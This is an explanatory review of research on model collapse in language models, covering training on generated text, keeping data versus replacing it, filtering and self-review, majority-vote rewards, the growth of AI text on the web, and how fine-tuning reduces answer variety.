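Both analyses assume that the generated data are fair samples from the model. A decoding rule that favours probable outputs can cause collapse much faster, even with unlimited data. If each generation of the "rain" and "snow" model produced its data at a temperature of 0.8, the probability of "rain" would rise from 70% to 93% in five generations, while greedy decoding would raise it to 100% in one. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), which treats repeated training as a random walk of the model's parameters, also finds that biased estimates speed up collapse.

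### The experiment in Nature

Shumailov and colleagues tested the loop on OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, lowering its perplexity on that kind of text from 115 to an average of 34. They then cut the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens, using beam search that kept five candidate continuations at each step. They trained the next model on these continuations. They repeated this for about ten generations and ran each version of the experiment five times.

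In the first version, the researchers trained each model for five passes and kept no original data. Perplexity on the original test articles got worse, but the article's description of the change, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or a rise of 20 to 28 points. Schaeffer and colleagues read the published graph as showing that perplexity rises, falls somewhat, and levels off 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, which fits a rise from 20 to 28. *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026), using data recovered from the graph, also describes a sharp rise within one generation and then a plateau.

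In the second version, each model trained for ten passes and a random 10% of the original data stayed in every training set. Performance declined only slightly. Neither version produced the endless deterioration or single repeated output that the theorems predict in the limit of infinitely many generations.

The researchers also used the first model, which had trained on real articles, to measure the perplexity of text from every later generation. The distribution shifted towards low perplexities, so the later models were writing more text that the first model was likely to produce. It also grew a long tail of very high perplexities, from text that the first model would almost never produce.

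The average loss can fall despite such a tail. Suppose every text starts with a perplexity of 20. If 90% of the texts then drop to 10 while the other 10% become errors with a perplexity of 1,000, the perplexity computed from the average loss still falls to 16.

Given one prompt about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about church architecture. The generation 5 model produced a long list of languages, and the generation 9 model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

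To check whether repetition was causing the collapse, the researchers penalised repeated text during generation. This made things worse, roughly doubling perplexity compared with the original. But the penalty also forces the model to choose less probable text, so the test doesn't show what would happen with ordinary random sampling.

Beam search also matters for the main result. It favours probable text, so it removes rare continuations from the first generated dataset, however large that dataset is. The experiment shows that this particular loop damages a small model, but not how much of the damage came from finite samples.

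### Separating sampling from training

Later experiments varied the way models sample and train. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, start from the fact that training on exact samples from a model's own distribution $q$ does not, on average, push its parameters in any direction. The expected gradient, which determines the update, is

$$\sum_y q(y)\,\nabla\log q(y)=\nabla\sum_y q(y)=\nabla 1=0$$

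Any steady change must therefore come from another part of the process. To find it, they had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 questions, trained it on its own answers for two passes, and repeated this for five rounds. Entropy fell by 60% between the first and fifth sets of answers, from 0.293 to 0.117 nats per token.

On average, the model kept 79.5% of its entropy from one round to the next. Switching off top-p sampling raised this to 85.6%, and training for one pass instead of two raised it to 94.4%. In the only run with both changes, entropy stayed flat, starting at 0.292 nats and ending at 0.296. The second pass has a large effect because the first pass has already changed the model, so the old answers are no longer fair samples of what it would write.

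In the standard loop, accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions barely changed, going from 57.3% to 56.7%. But accuracy on the 20% of answers the model was most confident in fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

*Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) traced some fast losses of variety to a mistake in setting the random seed for sampling. The seed is the number that determines a program's sequence of random draws. If a developer gives one seed to a whole batch of prompts in vLLM, a program for running language models, every prompt gets the same draws, so the same tokens tend to appear at the same positions in unrelated texts. Training makes those tokens more probable, and if the next generation reuses the seed, the same draws favour them again.

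Liu and Han trained StableLM-2-1.6B on 2,100 of its own continuations per generation. When all prompts shared one seed that was reused every generation, the share of distinct four-word sequences fell from 98% to 15% in three generations. It stayed at about 95% when the shared seed changed each generation, and above 99% when every prompt had its own seed. They found the same contrast between a reused shared seed and separate seeds in seven models. This seeding mistake can't explain the OPT-125m results, because that experiment used beam search, which makes no random draws.

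Separate seeds don't make the loop safe, though. Five of the eight models that Liu and Han tested still drifted slowly. After three generations, the perplexity of their text, as measured by another model, had risen by between a third and about 100%. The other three models became incoherent. One, Granite-3.3-2B, produced long runs of symbols in 93% of its texts, but the measure of distinct four-word sequences stayed near 100% because the nonsense differed from text to text.

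Restarting from the original model in each generation prevents damage from building up in the parameters, but the generated data can still carry errors forward. In *SIGMA* (2026), outputs narrowed mildly but steadily through 50 generations even with such restarts. Liu and Han found about the same results for StableLM-2-1.6B whether they restarted from the original model or continued from the latest one.

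### Fluent text with less variety

A model's loss on its own text can fall substantially. In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, Liu (2026) trained GPT-2 on 3,000 of its own texts in each generation. Between generations 0 and 10, its perplexity on its own text fell from 41.2 to 13.1, which is a drop in loss of 1.15 nats per token.

Someone who measured only vocabulary or average sentence complexity could have concluded that the writing had improved. Words became longer, sentences had deeper grammatical structure, and connecting words such as "however" and "moreover" became more than twice as common. But question marks fell by 92%, and passive constructions and parentheses each fell by more than half.

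Liu argues that a construction's grammatical complexity predicts its decline better than its rarity does. Across five models, the rank correlation with the rate of decline was 0.54 for complexity and 0.23 for rarity. When Liu fine-tuned on human text instead, the link with complexity disappeared. However, the result for GPT-2 alone was not statistically significant, and details varied between models. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, question marks became 44% more common. Liu's sampling settings also removed unlikely tokens and penalised repetition, so they may have affected which constructions survived.

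Loss on human text can also give a late warning. *Silent Collapse* (Zhang, 2026) ran the self-training loop with GPT-2 and wikitext2, and recorded the entropy of the model's predictions on a fixed set of examples and its perplexity on held-out human text.

| Generation | Entropy | Perplexity on held-out human text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 |
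| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 |

At generation 3, the model had lost 39% of its entropy but still predicted human text better than at the start. Zhang attributes this to common patterns, which survive longest and have the most influence on the average. That could explain why perplexity stayed low, but not why it improved. It may have improved because the model was still adapting to the style of Wikipedia.

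In five runs on a collection of simple stories, Zhang also found that entropy contracted first, typically two generations before perplexity got much worse. But the thresholds favour this order, because entropy only had to halve, while perplexity had to reach five times its lowest value.

### Confident answers with fewer correct facts

A model can also keep writing fluently while its answers become less accurate. In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on Wikipedia passages, replacing 25%, 50% or all of them with generated continuations. They tested the model on 100 questions in each of five subjects, including world religions and US history.

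When the training data included some human text, the model kept answering in the right format even after its accuracy began to fall. One question, based on a passage about Hernando Cortés, was about Spanish motives in the Americas. The original model chose the correct answer, expanding Spanish territory, with a probability of 99.9%. After six generations with 25% synthetic data, it chose escaping oppression at home, with a probability of 93.6%.

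Trained only on synthetic data, the model soon stopped giving usable answers, and its accuracy fell almost to chance. By generation 8, a sample continuation kept repeating the phrase "the neighboring kingdoms of". Yet between generations 5 and 10, the model's perplexity on its own text stayed stable while its perplexity on human text rose sharply.

These results come from one small model, and 100 questions per subject are too few to detect small changes. The individual examples also need caution because, in the run with only synthetic data, generation 0 already got the Cortés question wrong, although all the runs should have started from the same model. Sumit's model lost almost no accuracy over five rounds of training on short answers, so training a model on its own outputs doesn't always destroy factual knowledge quickly. In both experiments, though, the model's confidence became a worse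 guide to whether its answer was right.

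## Does keeping human data or checking the generated data prevent the collapse?

The worst results came from loops in which each model trained only on text from its predecessor. Developers can instead keep the original data and add generated text to it, or check the generated text before training on it. Keeping the original data usually stops errors from growing without limit, though the model may still end up worse than one trained on human text alone. Checking helps only with faults that the check can detect, and some checks also reduce variety.

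### Adding generated data instead of replacing the old

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared discarding earlier training data with keeping it, using language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters. The first model trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple stories totaling 470 million tokens. Each model then generated a dataset of the same size, and the next model trained from scratch on either the new stories alone or the new stories plus all earlier data.

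When new stories replaced old ones, held-out loss on TinyStories rose from generation to generation. When new stories were added to the old ones, held-out loss stayed level or fell. This held at every model size and at sampling temperatures of 0.3 and 1. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" text in this experiment is not human writing.

Accumulation also gives later models more data. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers replaced the old stories with synthetic datasets that grew to match the size of the accumulated data. Loss still rose, though more slowly, so the original data must have helped too.

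A simple average shows why. Suppose each generation's model consists of one number, the average of its training data, and that the average of each new batch misses the model's number by a random error $e_n$. If the batch replaces the old data, the next model is $\mu_n = \mu_{n-1} + e_n$. If it joins $n-1$ earlier batches of the same size, then

$$\mu_n = \mu_{n-1} + \frac{e_n}{n}$$

because the new batch is only one part in $n$. Squaring the errors and adding them up gives $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots$, which never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. With replacement the sum is $n$. If a purely synthetic batch $n$ times as large replaces the old data, the sum is $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$, which grows slowly but without limit.

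| Generations | Squared error, equal-sized replacement | Squared error, growing replacement | Squared error, accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues show that linear regression follows the same three patterns.

Accumulation protects the variance as well. In the earlier example of a bell curve with 100 samples per generation, replacement typically cut the variance to 37% of its starting value in 100 generations. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) restates a result by Joshua Kazdan and colleagues that, when data accumulate, the expected variance settles at a fraction $\sin(\pi/\sqrt n)/(\pi/\sqrt n)$ of the original. For $n = 100$, that is 98.4%, even though the original data make up less and less of the total.

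Accumulation worked less well when Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models called variational autoencoders on photographs of faces. Error kept rising, though far more slowly than with replacement. The generated faces still varied in major traits such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared.

### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Whether the face models collapsed depends on the definition. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions in use.

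| Definition | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic rise in loss | Loss on real data gets much worse, often with no stated threshold |
| Any rise in loss | Loss on real data is higher than after training on real data alone |
| Unbounded loss | Loss on real data keeps growing without limit over the generations |
| Collapsing variance | The outputs become nearly identical |
| Changed scaling | Extra data no longer helps as much as extra real data would |
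| Lost or blended modes | Whole categories of real data vanish or merge |
| Lost tails | Rare cases vanish |
| Invented data | The model produces things that the real source never would |

Sina Alemohammad and colleagues repeatedly trained an image generator on faces, adding synthetic images to the real ones. A standard measure of error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

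Schaeffer and colleagues say the language experiment in *Nature* counts as collapse because later models wrote text that the first model would never have produced, but that it doesn't count under the definitions based on unbounded loss, blended modes or lost tails. Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo also worked on the accumulation study, so they had a stake in this dispute. Still, Schaeffer and colleagues treat the disappearance of rare cases as a real threat, and bounded loss doesn't rule it out.

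### Why a fixed share of synthetic data can still hurt

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much gloomier result for a single round of training on mixed data. In the simplest version of their problem, real examples follow a line with slope $w$, synthetic examples follow one with slope $w+\delta$, and a share $p$ of the examples is synthetic. With unlimited data, the best fit to the mixture has the slope

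$$(1-p)\,w + p\,(w+\delta) = w + p\,\delta$$

Its squared error stays at $p^2\delta^2$ however much more of the same mixture the developer adds. The full theorem covers many dimensions and has extra terms, but it also leaves a floor that the error can't fall below, even in the limit of abundant data. Giving synthetic examples less weight lowers this floor, but removing it requires a weight that shrinks to zero.

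Dohmatob and colleagues stress that a synthetic share of 1% is enough to cause this form of collapse, but the resulting error floor can be very low. The floor is one ten-thousandth of the squared mismatch at a 1% share, one hundredth at 10%, and about one ninth at one third. If the squared mismatch is as large as the random noise in the data, the floor at 1% exceeds the ordinary estimation error only above about 10,000 examples per parameter.

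The two results are compatible because they describe different synthetic data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied a growing number of generations. In their linear model, the synthetic data are wrong only because earlier models had finite samples, so larger batches reduce the error in every generation. Dohmatob and colleagues increased the amount of data while keeping the mismatch between synthetic and real data fixed. Accumulating data can therefore prevent unbounded loss even when the model still meets the definition of collapse that counts any rise in loss.

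Text from a language model probably contains both kinds of error, because larger samples don't remove the bias from decoding rules or limited capacity.

### Conditions for accumulation to work

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, extend the positive result well beyond averages and straight lines. They analyse maximum-likelihood fitting, which chooses the parameters that give the training data the highest probability, and so minimises cross-entropy. In their loop, the latest model adds $n$ samples to all earlier data in each generation. Let $\theta^{(T)}$ stand for the parameters after $T$ generations, $\theta^*$ for the true ones and $d$ for the number of parameters. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

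$$\lVert\theta^{(T)}-\theta^*\rVert \le C\sqrt{\frac{\log(4d/\delta)}{n}} \quad\text{if}\quad n \ge c\,(\log T+1)^2\log^2\frac{7dT}{\delta}$$

The constants $C$ and $c$ don't depend on $T$, so the guarantee holds even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. The number of samples needed per generation, $n$, grows slowly as the loop gets longer. For a billion parameters and a 5% risk of failure, going from 100 generations to 10,000 raises $n$ by a factor of about 4.4.

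The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The model can represent the true source exactly.
- Different parameter settings give different distributions, and all of them allow the same set of outcomes.
- Near the true parameters, log probabilities change smoothly as the parameters change.
- The data carry information about every direction in which the parameters can move.
- Each generation samples fairly from the model, and training finds a suitable optimum.

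Barzilai and Shamir expect neural networks to meet most of their assumptions at least approximately. Some clearly hold. For example, a language model gives every token a nonzero probability. But large networks usually have many parameter settings that behave identically, so the data can't distinguish between all directions in parameter space. A finite model is also unlikely to represent human writing exactly, and truncated sampling doesn't draw from the model's full distribution.

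Without these conditions, keeping the human data is not always enough, as Barzilai and Shamir prove with artificial examples. For any sample size, they construct a family of distributions in which the first model is excellent but the second is bad with a fixed probability, even though all the original data remain in the training set. The problem does not arise for the same families when every sample is real.

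### Synthetic text in pretraining

The largest experiment suggests that one round of carefully made synthetic text can help. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model produced the synthetic text by either rephrasing web pages or writing new textbook-style chapters from keywords. The researchers measured held-out loss on Wikipedia articles and 14 other kinds of mostly human-written English text.

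Rephrased text alone was no better than web text. But at larger data budgets, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Textbook-style text did notably worse than web text, both alone and as two thirds of a mixture. A mixture with one third textbook-style text overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens. Kang and colleagues nevertheless describe the textbook mixtures as following the pattern that collapse theory predicts, a description that fits the two-thirds mixture better than the one-third mixture.

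In a finer search over proportions, the best share of rephrased text was about 30%. For textbooks, the best share was often below 5% in small runs and increased with scale. Rephrasings from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model produced better results than those from a 3-billion-parameter one, but those from the 70-billion-parameter version were no better than the 8-billion-parameter model's and sometimes worse.

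These gains don't contradict the theorem about fixed shares, which assumes that the real training data come from the same source as the test data. Here the real data are web pages, which differ from the test texts. If web text is off by 1 in some direction and synthetic text by 2 in the opposite direction, the errors cancel in a mixture that is one third synthetic. This can't be the whole explanation, because Kang and colleagues found that web text matched the word frequencies of the test texts most closely.

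The web text in the comparison was also unfiltered. Rewriting it in clear English works partly as a quality filter, so the gain over well-filtered human text could be smaller. The study measured loss, not the quality or variety of the models' outputs, and it stopped after one round.

### Filtering changes the weights of the data

Developers rarely train on everything that a model generates. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, treat a filter as a rule that accepts an answer $c$ to a prompt $x$ with probability $r(x,c)$. If $p$ is the model's distribution, the accepted answers have the distribution

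$$q(c\mid x) = \frac{p(c\mid x)\,r(x,c)}{\sum_{c'} p(c'\mid x)\,r(x,c')}$$

Suppose that 20% of a model's programs are correct, 30% compile but give wrong results, and 50% don't compile. Keeping only the programs that compile raises the correct share to 40%. If the next model learns this distribution exactly, all its programs compile, so applying the check again changes nothing. A filter can't change the relative frequency of answers that it accepts equally often. If it accepts every answer with the same probability, training proceeds as if there were no filter.

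A model that reviews its own work may drift towards this point, because the training that changes its answers also changes its judgement. Song and colleagues also show that if the model's acceptance probabilities stay within $\varepsilon$ of an external reviewer's, and that reviewer accepts at least a share $z$ of the answers, then using the model as reviewer changes the probability of any kind of training example by at most $\varepsilon/z$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $z = 0.5$, the limit is 10 percentage points. If the model gets worse and $z$ falls to 0.1, the limit rises to 50 points, so the same bias in the reviewer can do much more harm.

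The researchers tested several filters on four code models. In each of five rounds, they fine-tuned each model for 3,000 steps on 5,000 programs selected from its own output. The external filter kept only programs that compiled. Two other filters used the model's own scores, keeping either the quarter of its programs with the lowest perplexity or the quarter for which it scored the label "good" highest relative to "bad".

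The table shows pass@1 in percent on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short Python problems with automatic tests. The last column shows whichever self-made filter ended with the higher HumanEval+ score. This was the perplexity filter for Code Llama and the good-or-bad label for the other models.

| Model | Test | Before the loop | No filter | Compile check | Self-made filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
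| SantaCoder 1.1B | HumanEval+ | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| | MBPP+ | 29.4 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| StarCoder2 3B | HumanEval+ | 27.4 | 10.4 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
| | MBPP+ | 49.2 | 17.2 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | HumanEval+ | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| | MBPP+ | 58.2 | 8.2 | 12.7 | 7.1 |
| Code Llama 7B | HumanEval+ | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |
| | MBPP+ | 38.8 | 21.4 | 9.0 | 17.5 |

Every model got much worse under every filter. Compile checks slowed the decline in some cases and made it worse in others. The decline did not show up in training loss. When StarCoder2 trained without a filter, its training loss fell from 0.20 in the first round to 0.10 in the fifth, while its HumanEval+ score fell from 16.5% to 10.4%.

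The compile check did preserve valid code. In Qwen's fifth round, it raised the share of accepted programs that ran from 33% to 90%, but "ran" seems to include programs that stopped with an error. Of 500 programs from a loop with the compile check, 89% were counted as passing, but only 11% ran without any error. The other 78% stopped because a library was missing.

The evidence on self-review is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Song and colleagues write that the good-or-bad filter's acceptance scores rose as correctness fell, but in their tables its acceptance rate is fixed at 25% by design. That filter also had the best final HumanEval+ score for three of the four models. The perplexity filter fits their description better. For SantaCoder, the filter's recorded pass rate rose from 16.7% to 23.5% over five rounds, while the model's MBPP+ score fell from 14.3% to 3.2%. But for StarCoder2,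 the pass rate hardly changed.

Differences between the filters may also be partly due to chance. With the compile check unaltered, Qwen kept 23% of its original score on the standard HumanEval test. It kept only 4% when the researchers randomly reversed 5% of the check's decisions, but 26% when they reversed 20%. In another test, replacing 5% of each round's data with fresh, verified examples did not help.

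Much of the damage came in the first round, before errors could build up over generations. Fine-tuning on unfiltered generated code cut SantaCoder's HumanEval+ score from 17.1% to 9.2% in that round. Long fine-tuning on a small, narrow dataset may explain much of that drop. Fine-tuning on human code for the same number of steps would help separate this effect from that of the generated code.

### Rewards from a model's own majority vote

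Reinforcement learning can also use self-review. In one method, the model answers a question many times and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward, so nobody has to supply the correct answer. In the filtering formula, $r$ is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for all others, and it changes as the model changes.

Suppose each of 100 problems has one correct and one tempting wrong answer. The model gives the correct answer 60% of the time on 70 problems and 40% of the time on the other 30, for an average accuracy of 54%. If a majority vote over many samples chooses the training answers, training pushes the model towards the answer it already gives more often on each problem. Accuracy rises to 70%, although the model has received no new information. But the model now never gives the correct answer on the other 30 problems, so pass@k for large $k$ falls from nearly 100% to 70%.

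Rewarding a model for agreeing with the majority answer improves its accuracy when the majority is usually right. In 2025 Yuxin Zuo and colleagues used this method to more than double a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on AIME contest problems without the correct answers. However, the reward measures only agreement, so a model can also get the full reward by always giving the same wrong answer. Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues reported in the same year that accuracy in mathematics at first rose about as much as it did when training used correct answers, but longer training could favour confident wrong answers and make performance collapse.

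### Filters that remove variety

A filter that judges each example accurately by its own standard can also do harm. Qiao and colleagues consider a hospital that can't share patient records and keeps the synthetic records that look most like its own. They prove that if each generation keeps only the samples closest to a fixed target, the variance tends to zero, even when all the earlier data remain in the training set.

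If samples follow a bell curve, a filter that keeps the half closest to the mean leaves 14% of their variance. If each generation adds a filtered batch to the accumulated data and fits a new bell curve to all of it, the variance falls to 57% of the original after one generation, 14% after ten and 2% after 100. Without the filter, it would stay near 98%, even with only 100 samples per generation.

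In the general result, variance falls at least as fast as a power of the number of generations, so the decline is quick at first and then slows. Every sample the filter keeps is close to the target, so a developer who checks only average quality may see steady improvement. Qiao and colleagues proposed that institutions build a shared reference from their combined data without exchanging records, and found that this reduced the loss of diversity.

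Another approach is to discard everything a model wrote. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) studies this in an abstract game where a generator receives examples from an unknown language and must eventually produce only new, valid ones. Its own earlier outputs, including wrong ones, may reappear among the examples. Discarding them all isn't always enough, because everything after the first genuine example could be the generator's own output, which would leave it only that one example to learn from.

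Racca and colleagues prove that replay does no harm if a fixed number of examples is enough for every candidate language. If that number may depend on the language, replay can make a solvable task impossible. These results concern the worst case, in which an opponent chooses the examples, so they don't predict how often cleaning fails in practice.

### How much of the web is AI-generated?

Future training data will probably contain a lot of generated text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for pretraining. It estimates that about 24% of pages with enough text to analyse contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025,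 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

Programs that detect AI text make mistakes in both directions, so the share of pages they flag isn't the true share. If a detector flags a share $f$ of all pages, catches a share $s$ of the AI pages and wrongly flags a share $a$ of the human ones, the true share is

$$\frac{f-a}{s-a}$$

For English-only pages, the main detector wrongly flagged about 4.5% of human text and caught about 72.5% of fully AI-generated text. If it flagged 25% of English-only pages, the estimate corrected for these errors would be 30%. On pages that mixed English with another language, it flagged 28.5% even before 2022, when almost none of them can have contained AI text.

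Visokay and colleagues measured false alarms on those older pages and misses on labelled collections of AI text. Their statistical model combines two detectors. It lets error rates vary by language, and lets false-alarm rates also vary by page length and type of website. The correction is least certain outside English, where the main detector caught only 36% of AI text in a test set built with models from around 2023. If the detector catches a larger share of today's non-English AI text, the estimate for non-English pages is too high.

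AI text is unevenly spread. It appeared on 32.8% of English-only pages but 17.0% of pages with no English, and on 29.5% of .com pages but about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. The share was 27.5% for the least connected websites and 11.6% for the most connected. The estimate also counts pages, not training tokens, and treats a page that someone edited with AI the same as one that AI wrote entirely. Developers also filter web data before training on it.

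Exposure to generated text is therefore not evidence of damage. A more direct test is to train the same model on different years of the web. Guilherme Penedo and colleagues did something close to this in 2024 while building FineWeb, an open pretraining dataset. Phrases typical of chatbots were more common in the newest snapshots, but small models trained on those snapshots did not score worse on benchmarks. However, Visokay and colleagues estimate that only about 7% of .com pages contained AI text at that time.

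It is harder to draw conclusions from released models, because developers change the size, data and training methods from one version to the next. Leading models improved greatly between 2023 and 2026, while the share of AI text on the web rose. That is evidence against a catastrophic collapse so far, but better average performance could hide the loss of rare facts or unusual writing styles.

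## Why does fine-tuning make a model's answers more alike?

A model's answers can also lose variety in a single round of training on good data. A base model asked the same question many times gives answers that vary widely in both quality and content. After supervised fine-tuning or training on human feedback, its answers are usually much more alike. This can happen while the training loss falls and the typical answer improves, so neither the loss nor a test that scores answers one at a time reveals it.

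### When the data show one valid answer out of several

Suppose a prompt asks for a prime number below 10. The correct answers are 2, 3, 5 and 7. A base model gives each a probability of 20% and gives the remaining 20% to 9, which is not prime. The fine-tuning data contain the prompt once, with the answer 7.

The model computes a score $z_j$ for each candidate $j$ and converts the scores into probabilities $q_j$. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a score is

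$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = q_j - y_j$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for the answer in the data and 0 for every other. Training moves each score against its slope, so the score of 7 rises and the other four fall. Because those four start with equal probabilities, 2, 3 and 5 lose exactly as much as 9. The loss contains no information that three of them are correct.

| | Before | After 7 reaches 90% |
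|---|---|---|
| Loss on the answer in the data (nats) | 1.61 | 0.11 |
| Chance of a correct answer | 80% | 97.5% |
| Chance that two samples differ | 80% | 19% |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.61 | 0.46 |

Cross-entropy doesn't always have this effect. If the data contained the prompt thousands of times, with the four primes in equal numbers, the model would minimize its loss by giving each prime a probability of 25%. A model can also learn variety from similar prompts with different answers. But fine-tuning sets usually pair each prompt with one answer, and developers often make several passes over them, so the model can learn the particular answer to each prompt. The answers may also come from a single teacher model that nearly always says 7, in which case a model that fits the data perfectly will nearly always say 7 too.

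### Why confidence keeps growing

Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as a model grows more confident in the right answer, even after it has learned which answer to give. With two candidates, a score lead of 2 gives the right answer a probability of 88% and a loss of 0.127 nats. Doubling both scores raises the probability to 98.2% and cuts the loss to 0.018. Once a model ranks every training answer first, it can lower the loss further just by making its scores larger. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent increases a linear classifier's weights without limit if a boundary can separate the training data perfectly.

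Larger scores also affect new problems, including those where the model ranks a wrong answer first. If the wrong answer leads by 2, doubling the scores cuts the right answer's probability from 12% to 1.8%. Greedy decoding still gives the wrong answer, but pass@16 on that problem drops from 87% to 25%.

Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) observed this effect in Llama-3-8B in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*. They fine-tuned the base model on 12,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset, training it to give the answer without any reasoning, and tested it on 500 others.

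| Passes over the data | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@k, about 4,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

On any one problem, pass@1 and pass@k rise and fall together, so their averages can move in opposite directions only if the model becomes more likely to solve some problems and less likely to solve others. The model's confidence fits this explanation. The probability of its greedy answer rose throughout training, but by the end only a small fraction of its highly confident answers were correct. Near the end of the first epoch, further training on the easiest problems already lowered pass@256, even though the model had not seen those problems before.

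When a model gets thousands of attempts at a short answer, some of its successes are lucky guesses, so the last column overstates what the model can work out. The effect was also much weaker when Chen and colleagues trained the same base model on written-out solutions. Pass@1 rose from 4.3% to 9.9% over five passes. Pass@64 rose from 51.2% to 61.7% by the third pass and then fell to 60.9%, a drop about as large as the measurement error.

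Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, did find a decline with written-out solutions. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B for ten passes over 30,000 reworded problems from GSM8K and MATH. Pass@1 kept improving long after pass@4 and pass@32 had peaked. Across 100 solutions to each GSM8K problem, Gemma's final answers and the sequences of arithmetic steps leading to them became more alike, as the model converged on a single solution whether or not it was correct.

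Dang and colleagues relate the decline to how unevenly success is spread across problems. If $s$ is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, then the average pass@k is at most

$$1-\left[\left(\mathbb{E}[1-s]\right)^2+\mathrm{Var}(s)\right]^{k/2}$$

For $k=2$ this limit is exact. In the earlier example, both models have a pass@1 of 50%. The one that solves every problem half the time has no variance in success rate across problems and a pass@2 of 75%, while the one that always solves the same half of the problems has a variance of 0.25 and a pass@2 of 50%. Fine-tuning raised the average success rate, which improves pass@k, but it also pushed success rates on individual problems towards 0 or 1, which lowers pass@k.

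### Training that preserves more variety

Chen and colleagues changed the loss so that it stops rewarding confidence early. If a developer plans to draw $N$ samples, the model needs only a fair chance of producing the correct answer at least once. The new loss is therefore the negative log probability of that event:

$$-\log\left[1-(1-q)^N\right]$$

$q$ is the model's probability for the answer in the data. For $N=1$ this is ordinary cross-entropy. For $N=256$, an answer with probability 0.1% still receives 88% of the gradient it would get under cross-entropy, one at 1% receives 21%, and one at 5% receives almost none. Training then shifts to problems the model is unlikely to solve.

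On MATH with written-out solutions, this loss with $N=64$ raised pass@64 after five training passes from 60.9% to 64.3%, but lowered pass@1 from 9.9% to 7.8%. The developer therefore must know in advance how many samples users will draw. In formal theorem proving, where a computer checks each step, models trained with different limits found different proofs. Five such models together proved 43.6% of the theorems in a standard test, compared with 39.5% for the ordinary model given the same total number of attempts.

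Dang and colleagues avoided most of this trade-off by averaging the weights of two checkpoints, one from after the first pass and one from late in training. The averaged Gemma model had a higher pass@1 and a higher pass@k than the late checkpoint. The averaged model also did 5% to 7% better on MATH problems when a majority vote or a separate scoring model chose among many samples. Averaging still helped a larger model trained on general reasoning data, whose pass@k had kept rising during training, but more slowly.

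Raising the temperature also made the solutions more varied, but it lowered the accuracy of each attempt, and pass@k did not match the averaged model's at any temperature. Random sampling also wastes attempts on repeated answers. Dang and colleagues estimated that trying Gemma's four most probable distinct answers would solve 83% of GSM8K problems, compared with 67% for four random samples. The model therefore often still gave correct alternatives some probability, but too little for them to appear in a few samples.

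### Raters who prefer familiar text

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a model trained to predict which answers human raters prefer. In 2023 Robert Kirk and colleagues reported that RLHF reduced variety both among answers to one prompt and between answers to different prompts. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists low entropy as a characteristic of models trained with RLHF, along with a possible loss of calibration, which makes their probabilities a worse guide to how often they are right.

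*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the narrowing occurs because raters systematically favour familiar text, and reports evidence of this bias in preference datasets.

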